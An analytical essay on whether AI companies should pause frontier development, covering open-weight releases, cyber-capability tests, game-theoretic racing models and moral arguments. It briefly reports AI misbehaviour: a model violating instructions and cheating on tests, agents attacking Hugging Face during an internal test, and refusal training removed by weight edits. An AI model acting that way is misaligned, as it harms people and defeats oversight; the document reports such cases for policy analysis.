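The delay a pause can achieve before anyone first crosses the danger threshold depends on who takes part. In a hypothetical example without a pause, developer A would cross in month 0, B in month 2, C in month 6 and D in month 8, and D would publish its weights as soon as its model was ready. If there is a pause, we assume that developers who join it never restart and the others carry on as before.

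| Who pauses | First to cross | Delay gained | Time from first crossing to open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A, month 0 | None | 8 months |
| A | B, month 2 | 2 months | 6 months |
| A and B | C, month 6 | 6 months | 2 months |
| A, B and C | D, month 8 | 8 months | None |

If developer A pauses alone, developer B limits the delay to two months. If A and B pause together, developer C limits it to six months. Persuading C to join might take a treaty, and would extend the delay by only two more months because developer D is close behind C.

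Anyone with the hardware can deploy D's system from month 8 onward, no matter who pauses, so the length of the pause and the time left before the open release add up to eight months. If A crosses the threshold in month 0 and its system turns out to be safe, A has eight months to prepare for D's release with it. If A, B and C all hold off until then, the first system above the threshold is one that anyone can download, and nobody has had an equally capable system to prepare with. They could also, for example, pause for five months and then cross, which would leave three months before D's release.

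If D joins the pause too, the limit comes from a fifth developer, which can build on any model weights the paused developers have already published. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter analysis of Z.ai's August 2026 model, reports that Z.ai built the model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and only extended the later stages of training. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another company with enough chips and training tasks could have attempted the same step.

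C and D may be the same company. The best Chinese models are nearly all open-weight, and Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after announcing the model. According to Interconnects, Z.ai probably releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If only American companies paused, the open release could therefore come a few weeks after the first Chinese crossing. It could also come much later, because Chinese laboratories seem to be moving towards keeping their best models proprietary, according to Anthropic's *2028* paper.

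### One company or thousands of users

Everyone further back than the second-place developer makes up the tail, and an open release gives all of them the publisher's model at once.

| | Second-place developer | Tail after an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Date of arrival in the example | Month 2, 6 or 8, depending on who pauses | Month 8 |
| Independent actors | One | Anyone with the hardware, possibly thousands |
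| Compute to run the system | Its own or rented data centres, enough for many copies at once | Anything from a few servers to a state's data centres |
| Monitoring, regulation and recall | Possible for a government with authority over the company | The publisher can't monitor or recall copies, but governments can regulate large computing sites |

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw a model. AISI points out that all of these depend on controlling access, so a developer that publishes its weights gives them up permanently. Refusal training stays in a published model, but users can often reverse it easily. GLM-5.3 refused only 6 per cent of harmful requests after Anthropic's researchers altered its weights, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

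Regulation has to act before publication for the same reason. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that independent testers examine the most powerful models and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of any that fail. He compares this to aviation regulation, but while an authority can ground an aircraft already in service, it can't withdraw a file that people have copied onto their own machines. The American government also has no direct authority over what Z.ai publishes. Its framework for reviewing models is voluntary and reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

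Hardware limits the tail more than the law does, at least at first. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered copy at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power. A user who rents a few servers can attack a company with such a model but can't run the kind of swarm that a large AI company could. However, a swarm might get its hardware by hijacking other people's servers, as Amodei fears.

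This limit weakens with time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier's performance within a year. Open models are also cheap to run on rented machines. A full run on AISI's simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which gets equally far. A million dollars would pay for more than 20,000 runs with GLM-5.2.

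The second-place developer usually sets the date of the first crossing because it is ahead of the tail. The exception is the bottom row of the first table, where the second-place developer publishes its weights and everyone crosses at the same time. A government worried about a single company can negotiate with it, inspect it or offer it better safety methods. But once the weights are public, protection has to work against the least careful user for as long as copies exist.

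An example with invented numbers shows why the length of protection matters. Suppose 100 groups run altered copies of a dangerous model, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance per month of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 10 per cent in the first month and 70 per cent within a year. A defence that stops nine in ten attempts cuts the one-year risk to 11 per cent, but unless the defence improves, the cumulative risk reaches 70 per cent after ten years.

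The calculation treats the groups as independent, which is only partly right. They all run copies of the same model, so a defence that works against one copy may work against the rest, and a flaw that one group discovers may spread to all of them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and its head, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases whom The Next Web also quotes, calls that overstated, saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

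### Whether a safe first arrival ends the danger

Any estimate of how much risk a pause removes depends on an assumption about what happens after the first developer finishes safely. If that developer can protect everyone from later systems, only the risk up to that point counts. Otherwise, each later developer adds its own risk.

Gan calculates both cases in his model of two countries, where arriving means completing the takeoff.

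| What the countries do | Risk if a safe first arrival ends the danger | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months and do safety research | 7% | 79% |
| The leader never pauses but goes only just fast enough to stay ahead | 67% | 67% |

With a 24-month mutual pause, the leader arrives without a catastrophe in 93 cases out of 100. If its arrival doesn't end the danger, the follower later causes a catastrophe in 72 of those 93. If only the leader pauses, for 12 months, it arrives without a catastrophe in 71 cases, but a catastrophe follows in 65 of them.

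The later risk is so high partly because the follower still learns about safety at only half the leader's normal rate, and partly because it keeps copying from the leader after the leader arrives. By then it has a far stronger system to copy, so it passes quickly through the most dangerous levels with little safety knowledge.

A very slow leader avoids this. In the bottom row of the table, the leader puts 0.85 per cent of its compute into capability research and a quarter into safety, and takes 47 months to finish. The follower has little to copy, so it also moves slowly and has more time to learn about safety. Both countries finish at about the same time, so there is hardly any later risk to add, and the two figures are equal.

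For a leader acting alone, a 12-month pause followed by a fast finish is therefore much better than the slow approach if a safe first arrival ends the danger, and much worse if it doesn't. In a weighted average of the two columns, the pause is better only if the chance that a safe first arrival ends the danger is above about 42 per cent. This threshold is only as reliable as Gan's illustrative inputs, but it shows how much the choice depends on that chance, which the model can't be used to estimate.

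Gan calls the end of danger "a substantive termination assumption, not a result of the model". His only example of how the danger might end is "a defensive intervention". The leader could conceivably end the danger in several ways, but all of them have serious problems.

A country could use force to stop a rival's AI development. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line and that a country could win a lasting victory only by permanently disabling its rival. It would have to conquer the other country, destroy its ability to do AI research and monitor it from then on, or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson call such a pre-emptive attack a moral abomination that would probably provoke escalation, perhaps nuclear. A rival that saw the attack coming might also strike first. Even a successful attack on Chinese laboratories wouldn't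 remove copies of their models from computers in other countries.

The leader could try to stay so far ahead that later arrivals don't matter. This might work if self-improving AI gives the first country to build it a growing advantage. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and the leader would still be limited by hardware and electricity. Anthropic also writes that calling the competition a race gives the false impression of a finish line. Even a large lead doesn't stop a weaker system from doing harm, so the leader would have to use its lead to develop defences that other people adopt.

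The leader could also give its safety methods away, which wouldn't require attacking anyone. In Gan's model, when the first arrival doesn't end the danger, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94 per cent risk. The risk falls to 62 per cent if the follower learns about safety at the leader's normal rate instead of half that rate, and to 47 per cent if it keeps its slower rate but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Sharing safety methods helps less with the tail, because a user who alters a model's weights can remove its safety training along with its refusals.

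That leaves defence, which means using the leader's system to protect everyone else before less safe systems arrive. This is the most plausible reading of Gan's example, and cybersecurity offers a small test of that strategy.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. The company said it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level, so it gave the model to selected defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and the programme was an attempt to use that time.

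The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also says that the makers of the Firefox browser, using the model, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as in an average month of 2025.

GLM-5.3, released in August, did about as well as Mythos Preview at building exploits in Anthropic's tests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to attack the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On a harder set of tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and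 two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, solved none.

The head start therefore lasted between four and six months. The shorter figure runs from the April launch to Z.ai's announcement in August, and the longer one runs to 29 September, by which date Anthropic's researchers had altered the published weights. Both are a little shorter than the six to seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index.

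Anthropic sells access to closed models and has an interest in warning people about open ones, so outside tests are useful. CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues report. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular recorded the model succeeding in multistage attacks. In separate tests, Irregular caught the model violating its instructions, so people who download GLM-5.3 may have to worry about it acting unprompted as well as about criminals misusing it.

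GLM-5.3 may not have caught up with Mythos Preview in every kind of hacking. Building an exploit is only one step of an attack, and open models have been further behind on long attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network, which GLM-5.2 did not finish. For long attacks, the head start may have been longer than six months.

Four to six months was enough time to find thousands of flaws, but not to make software safe from a model of that level. Developers still have to fix each flaw, and users have to install the update. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI showed in October that GLM-5.3 identified the flaws from those fixes and wrote working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Any published fix can therefore help an attacker until users have the update, and the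 attacker now needs only an open-weight model.

Kumari reports that Anthropic's researchers, working with GLM-5.3, also found previously unknown flaws that the defenders had missed. These were in a browser, wireless and graphics drivers, and network-connected devices. In one session, the model combined several of the browser flaws into an attack that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious web page. Given public information about two known flaws, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a combined attack for $20.40. The model worked for eight hours and needed 20 minutes of a person's attention.

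Meanwhile, the best closed models had improved. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Defenders who had spent the summer preparing for attackers with Mythos Preview's abilities now had to prepare for stronger ones. If open models take as long to catch up as they did before, this head start will also last only a few months.

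Project Glasswing delayed a release, but Anthropic went on building more capable models. Under a frontier pause, the strongest attacker's capabilities would stay at the same level for longer, and defenders could work through one set of flaws before the next appeared. That would have helped in this case because fixing and updating software was the slow part, and it doesn't require a new model. A pause would help only if open-weight developers also paused or stayed below that level.

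The test was also easier than stopping a misaligned system from taking over. Software flaws are separate problems that defenders can find and report to whoever maintains the program, and each repair protects every user who installs it, whichever model attacks them. Nobody has a list of what a misaligned swarm above the danger threshold might do. The defenders also had a model as strong as the one they were preparing for, which they would not have if every careful developer had stopped below the threshold.

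## Whether a pause only changes who deploys first

If the careful developers stop below the danger threshold, a developer who did not stop will build the first system above it. The last step of the argument against pausing is that this developer will be less careful, so the pause changes who creates the risk and may increase it.

Anthropic has used this argument to explain why it dropped its own pause commitment in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had set capability levels and the protections each required, and the company had committed to pausing development if it fell short, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

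### Pauses that end in time

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes two ways for a developer to pause unilaterally. It can "burn a lead" by slowing down only for as long as it stays ahead, or it can "drop out of the race" and accept that others will overtake it.

If the leader pauses for no longer than its lead, it still deploys first, after more safety work on its system, so the objection that a pause only changes who deploys first doesn't apply. But the leader has to know how far ahead it is, and it can misjudge this by relying on public benchmark scores, as OpenAI would have the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

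A pause can be worth the risk that a follower deploys first. Suppose it would lower the chance that the leader's system causes a catastrophe from 30 to 20 per cent, while the follower's system would carry a 40 per cent chance. If only the first deployment matters, the pause reduces the overall risk as long as the follower has less than a 50 per cent chance of deploying first.

Carlsmith himself doubts that the leading developer would have much of a lead to use for slowing down. If everyone is racing, including developers who want a lead so that they can slow down later, nobody may get far ahead.

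### A break-even test for dropping out

When a pause continues past the point where the follower draws level, the follower deploys first. Let $p_L$ be the probability that the leader's system would be catastrophic and $p_F$ the same probability for the follower's. The leader stops and shares its safety work, which cuts the follower's risk by a fraction $s$. If only the first deployment matters, the pause lowers the risk when

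$$p_F(1-s) < p_L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > 1-\frac{p_L}{p_F}$$

If the leader's risk is 30 per cent and the follower's is 40 per cent, shared safety work has to cut the follower's risk by more than a quarter to bring it below the leader's. All the probabilities in the table are invented, including the 50 and 60 per cent, which come from Carlsmith's illustration of a race between two countries.

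| Risk from the leader's system | Risk from the follower's system | Cut in the follower's risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | None |
| 30% | 30% | Any cut at all |
| 50% | 60% | More than 17% |
| 30% | 40% | More than 25% |
| 30% | 60% | More than 50% |
| 10% | 40% | More than 75% |

In the second row, alignment is equally hard for everyone. The pause then only delays deployment, unless somebody learns something useful in the meantime, which would also lower the risk. Anyone who thinks every developer is equally likely to fail should therefore welcome the delay, even if they put that likelihood at 90 per cent.

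As a rough estimate, at the rate of learning Gan assumes for ordinary safety research, a cut of a quarter, from 40 to 30 per cent, would take the follower a little over four months if it adopts everything the leader learns, and a little over eight if it adopts half. A halt that delays the first crossing by 8 to 12 months would probably be long enough, but a follower that doesn't believe its system is dangerous may adopt nothing.

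The test sets too high a bar for pauses if a safe first system doesn't protect anyone from the next one. In that case, a leader that goes ahead adds its own risk to the follower's. If the leader's risk is 30 per cent, the follower's is 40 per cent, and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 58 per cent. If the leader stops for good, the risk is 40 per cent, even if it shares no safety work. Carlsmith argues, without giving numbers, that rushing alongside a rival can add risk when the two alignment efforts don't fail in exactly the same cases. If the follower's system fails whenever the leader's does, the risk is 40 per cent either way.

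Most people will fall somewhere between these extremes. Assuming failures are independent and nothing is shared, stopping for good is safer if a safe leader has less than about a 64 per cent chance of being able to protect everyone.

The test is too favourable to pauses for anyone who also cares who wins. Carlsmith's two countries each prefer a world that they lead. In the case where only the first deployment matters, if the leader values a safe future under the follower at 80 per cent of one under itself, the required cut in risk rises from 25 to 69 per cent. If the leader puts the value at 70 per cent or less, even a perfectly safe follower isn't good enough. Someone with that view objects mainly to the follower's politics, so no amount of shared safety work will change their mind.

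### How careful the followers are

Most of the published evidence is about Chinese developers. Anthropic, which competes with them, collected much of it in its *2028* paper. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. None had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.

Anthropic also cites a CAISI test of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a model from 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round refusal training, the model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. An independent assessment in April 2026 similarly found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was far more likely than American frontier models to comply with requests related to such weapons.

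These tests measure misuse, in which a model obeys a malicious person, and not misalignment. Either problem may occur without the other. A model that refuses every criminal might still break out of its test environment. A developer that neglects refusals may well neglect alignment too, but the tests don't show that. A laboratory that publishes no evaluations may still run them.

There is less evidence about misalignment itself, and it doesn't clearly favour the leaders. GLM-5.3 violated its instructions in Irregular's tests, but the most serious known case of 2026, the attack on Hugging Face, involved a leader's agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, acknowledges "rare occurrences of misalignment" in today's models and warns that they could compound as models build their successors. Counting incidents can't settle who is more careful, though, because the leaders'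 more capable agents can do more when they misbehave, and a company that looks harder for problems will find more of them.

Competition also affects how careful the leading developers are. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, describes this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026). Most people understood the old policy to require that models at the next capability levels be protected against theft by state-backed attackers. The company's leadership thought it might well reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protection ready by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or security so strict that it would slow the company just as much. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that Anthropic's models fell below the levels that would trigger a pause. He doesn't think the company made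 unreasonable judgements, and he considers the new policy better for safety. Still, a careful developer changed its own standard after finding that it couldn't meet it while keeping up with its rivals.

If a single company pauses, the evidence about China hardly matters, because the next developer in line is American. Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning, but he declines to name them.

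Supporters of unilateral pauses reply that even a reckless developer doesn't want to lose control of its own system. A developer's carefulness matters most if alignment is moderately hard, when it might reduce the risk of losing control from 60 per cent to 30. If alignment is easy, the follower will probably manage it too, and if it is extremely hard, even the careful leader will fail.

Chinese developers are probably less careful about misuse and less open about testing. The evidence also gives some reason to expect a higher risk of misalignment, but not enough to justify a gap as large as the one between 10 and 40 per cent in the last row of the table.

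### The case for stopping alone

*Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a forum essay on how the world might react to a pause by Anthropic, argues that a pause that costs the leader a great deal of money would be a striking public warning. This is its answer to the claim that worse developers would simply move ahead. In a follow-up comment, its author calls that claim "really far from obvious" because a unilateral pause would have a huge impact.

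In one version of the idea, Anthropic would stop capability work for three months, put all its effort into safety, let outsiders verify this, and ask OpenAI and Google DeepMind to join. Supporters argue that governments would then have to take the danger more seriously, pointing to the attention Anthropic attracted when it made the much smaller sacrifice of withholding Mythos Preview.

A three-month pause might also be short enough for Anthropic to keep its lead, if it had one. But most models have held first place for less than three months, so pausing would be a risk.

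Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if everyone shared his views there would be a global pause, since he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10 and 90 per cent. He was less sure about partial pauses, which might leave development to people who worried less about the risks. He still thought, with very low confidence, that an American law against larger training runs would probably be good because of the message it would send, even with weak enforcement and no progress abroad. He expected a pause by executive order to do harm if the next president was likely to overturn it.

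Stopping also leaves followers with less to copy, which lengthens the catch-up time. Carlsmith notes that a developer that has dropped out can put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away. In the break-even test, those results would cut the follower's risk.

His remaining reasons are partly moral. A developer may find it unacceptable to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else will do it anyway. It may also want to act as it hopes everyone in its position would.

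### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation that is missing. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, agrees that one laboratory pausing alone would accomplish little, but thinks stopping may be a responsible course for frontier developers in general.

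Karnofsky doubts that the alarm would work. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but can't yet convince others that they are dangerous. He gives the example of weapons-related risks at Anthropic, which turned on stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects the grey zone to last a long time, and thinks that a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

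A company that dropped out would also lose much of its influence. Karnofsky expects that its rivals would raise money and hire researchers more easily. He compares the situation to offering a draw in a game, which is most convincing when the player offering it is winning. Investors also have a great deal at stake. According to Dawn, in mid-2026 a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. If revenue fell, a company that had dropped out would have less money for the safety research it is supposed to share.

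Carlsmith worries that democratic countries could lose ground to authoritarian ones, which might use AI to gain lasting military and economic dominance. He supports serious efforts at restraint, but thinks people in AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this risk.

Many of these arguments come from people with a stake in the answer. Anthropic would lose money by pausing, and Karnofsky disclosed in 2023 that he is married to its president. Their reasons may still be sound, but if a leader can use its position to make AI safer, there should be results to show it. Karnofsky says some of the most promising AI legislation so far draws heavily on policies like Anthropic's, but he sees no law close to requiring specific ambitious protections or a pause under set conditions.

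He thinks a unilateral pause could turn out to be right, on moral grounds as well as for its effects. But he objects to promising one in advance because he can't reliably specify the conditions, which would depend on the political climate and on how much evidence of danger the company could show.

A pause shorter than the company's lead avoids most of the drawbacks on this list. The company would keep its place and most of its revenue, and it would still send a signal, though a weaker one. Dropping out is much harder to defend on its consequences alone, unless the follower is about as careful as the leader or even a safe leader couldn't protect anyone.

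### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but points out, correctly, that someone else would otherwise take the job. Glover notes that a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber could say the same. Few people would accept the excuse from them, but he thinks anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it very hard to refute.

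A common reply is to ask what would happen if everyone acted that way. Carlsmith's developer, who follows the policy it hopes others would follow, reasons similarly. Glover isn't convinced. He argues that if the question takes into account what other people will actually do, it gives the same answer as looking at the consequences of one person's act. If it doesn't, its answer can lead to disaster. For example, a country that disarms alone during a nuclear stand-off may be acting nobly, but its enemies may destroy it.

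Glover thinks the side effects of refusing are better reasons to refuse. A scientist who turns down a weapons job can do useful research that the other applicants would probably not have done. The refusal may lower the standing of weapons work among colleagues, and the scientist can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover says it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell refused, while an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be justified in accepting. The world's leading AI developer is much closer to Russell's position than to the obscure scientist's.

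An individual researcher at an AI company adds only a little to the speed of progress. In Glover's example of such small contributions, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans, and every bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice a single missing bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm, which is one whole lunch. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose work brings the first crossing forward by a day has made a difference of one day, however many others are working on it.

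According to *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on Glover's paper, Glover concludes that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but that many acts that seem to make none have effects people overlook. He also discusses what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that a person should refuse to take part in evil even if it will happen anyway. He sees a practical benefit in such refusals, because they "help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

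The excuse that someone else would do it anyway is weaker for an AI leader than for the scientist. Another chemist would do the scientist's job at about the same time, but a follower would cross the threshold months after the leader would have, and the delay would be longer if it had no leader to copy. If a safe leader can't protect anyone from the next system, the follower's deployment also adds to the leader's instead of replacing it.

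The companies make the stronger claim that someone else would do it worse. Pomona College's notes mention a well-known case of this kind from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim, a visitor, shoots one of them himself. A developer that accepts a 30 per cent risk to prevent a rival's 40 per cent risk makes a similar choice with much worse information, because it has to estimate both risks, while Jim knows what the captain will do. The developer also makes money if it decides that its own risk is lower.

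Glover worried about this kind of bias. He thought that if people came to believe wrongdoing is acceptable whenever it makes no difference, they would use bad arguments to excuse terrible acts. Outside evaluators with access to several companies, as Amodei proposes, could at least check an American developer's opinion of itself by comparing the developer with its American rivals, but nobody has such access to both American and Chinese developers.

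## How rivals respond, and when mutual restraint holds

In the calculations so far, followers work as hard as before when the leader stops, and slow down only because they have less to copy. A real rival might also speed up because first place is now within reach, or slow down because it fears the same catastrophe. In two economic models from late 2026, each company chooses its speed, and the results show when self-interested companies would hold back.

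### When two companies pace each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a game between two AI companies. Each chooses how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and can change its speed at any time. A safety level, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed $g$, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk while the more capable of the two models is at or below the safety level. While it is above that level, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits.

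An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither company could do better by changing only its own. In the racing equilibrium, both companies develop at full speed forever. In the pacing equilibrium, a company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety level, possibly zero, then stops until either the safety level or its rival catches up. Once the companies are level, they both wait for the safety level to catch up and then advance at the same speed as it does.

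Amodei's rule lets a leader slow down only while it keeps its lead. In this equilibrium, however, the leader gives up its lead because its rival will hold back only when the two are level.

Which equilibrium is possible depends on the hazard of racing, $\lambda$, averaged over a race that starts at the safety level. It also depends on how fast a company's profit grows with its own capability ($\alpha$) and falls as its rival's capability grows ($\beta$).

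| Hazard of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing, but not lasting mutual pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing, but not racing |

A company that races adds capability faster than one that paces, by $1-g$. Its profits grow with its own progress, at a rate set by $\alpha$, and shrink with its rival's, at a rate set by $\beta$. When both companies race, each one's profits therefore grow faster than if both paced, by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. If the hazard is lower than that, both prefer racing. A company whose rival will race anyway gives up more profit growth by slowing down, $(1-g)\alpha$, so it will slow down alone only at a higher hazard.

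Between the two limits, the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts slightly ahead, and racing at once is worth 0.345 to it per unit of its current profit. Slowing down is worth 0.340 if the rival catches up and keeps racing, and about 0.370, by their formulas, if the rival slows down too. The leader therefore gains 7 per cent by slowing down if its rival does the same, and loses 1.5 per cent if the rival keeps racing.

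Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. But if safety is far enough behind, the leader races forever, even when its rival would have been willing to pace, because safety would take too long to catch up and the leader's existing model would stay dangerous in the meantime. This is a reason to start pacing early.

Fudenberg and Koh then let companies keep new models hidden for a fixed time before deploying them. Suppose two companies have agreed to move at half speed and one secretly runs at full speed for six months. It gains three months of full-speed progress before the other notices, and the other can't win that back by racing. Pacing then works between the two limits only if the hiding time is short enough. Embedded evaluators, who would report on a company's unreleased models, could shorten that time.

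The model assumes that a hidden AI system does no harm until its owner deploys it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test. It also leaves out what the follower can learn from the leader and the possibility that a pause speeds up safety research. On the other hand, it assumes that companies care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. They would slow down more readily if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

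### Three companies racing for one prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much faster companies develop AI when they compete than when one rule binds them all. Three laboratories each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. If they avoid a catastrophe, one laboratory wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that finishes the takeoff earlier is more likely to win it.

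| What the laboratories do | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows drastically, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | About 20 months for the two | 57% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row lists assumptions that Gan takes mostly from the AI Futures Project's example. He then sets the strength of the prize as an incentive so that three competing laboratories would choose to spend 50 per cent. The model therefore can't show that a prize is what drives real companies, only how strong the incentive would have to be to produce that spending.

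A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard by about 0.083, compared with 0.0025 under a common rule. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from the fear of losing the prize. Another 0.005 comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the hazard it causes.

When one laboratory slows to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent, since each now has one fewer serious competitor. Under Gan's arrival formula, that cut causes a delay of only about two months, because research speed rises with the square root of compute and the stock of chips keeps growing. The one laboratory's restraint achieves 27 per cent of the industry-wide risk reduction that the same restraint would achieve if it bound everyone.

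Less drastic restraint does even less to slow rivals. If one laboratory cuts its research to 10 per cent, the others cut theirs only to 46 per cent. If the cut is very small, rivals could either slow down or speed up. They slow down if the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, and speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline lies exactly between the two cases.

He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and sets no limit on speed. If audits led every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, competing laboratories would feel safer and race harder, using the other 75 per cent for capability research. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 per cent.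 With the same share of compute going to safety under a common rule, the risk would be 4 per cent.

These results do not include a foreign follower. In Gan's two-country model, an American industry that slowed to 0.06 per cent would lose its lead after about 13.6 months, long before its 69 months were up. The best constant pace for global survival that still keeps the lead is to spend 2.5 per cent on capability research, which leaves a global risk of 57 per cent.

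### Why complete openness would slow everyone

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if each one published its capability findings immediately. This is surprising because publication usually speeds up research.

In Gan's ideal case of complete openness, all the laboratories work from one shared frontier. A laboratory that does more research brings everyone's finishing date forward equally, so it can't improve its chance of winning the prize. It also changes the risk and the date in the same proportion for itself as for the others, so the best pace for one laboratory is also best for the industry. The laboratories use 0.06 per cent of their compute for capability research under complete openness, compared with 0.33 per cent when Gan removes only the prize and keeps them separate.

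Real open-weight releases are very different from this. Gan points out that they come after a delay, which gives the publisher a head start, and that companies keep some of their research private. His model also leaves out the fact that published findings reach foreign rivals. In addition, a model's weights don't include everything its developer learned while making it.

Followers do most of the sharing, and a leader that publishes nothing can still get ahead by racing. Measures against distillation make a lead last longer, which increases the incentive to race for it. Full openness would also give every finding to the tail, including people who have no reason to slow down.

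### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training in 2026, though neither stopped all capability work.

| Company | What it stopped | When | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Summer, disclosed on 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | September | 11 days |
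| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next flagship model | From November | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks and followed the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, while the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold even after the two weeks. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

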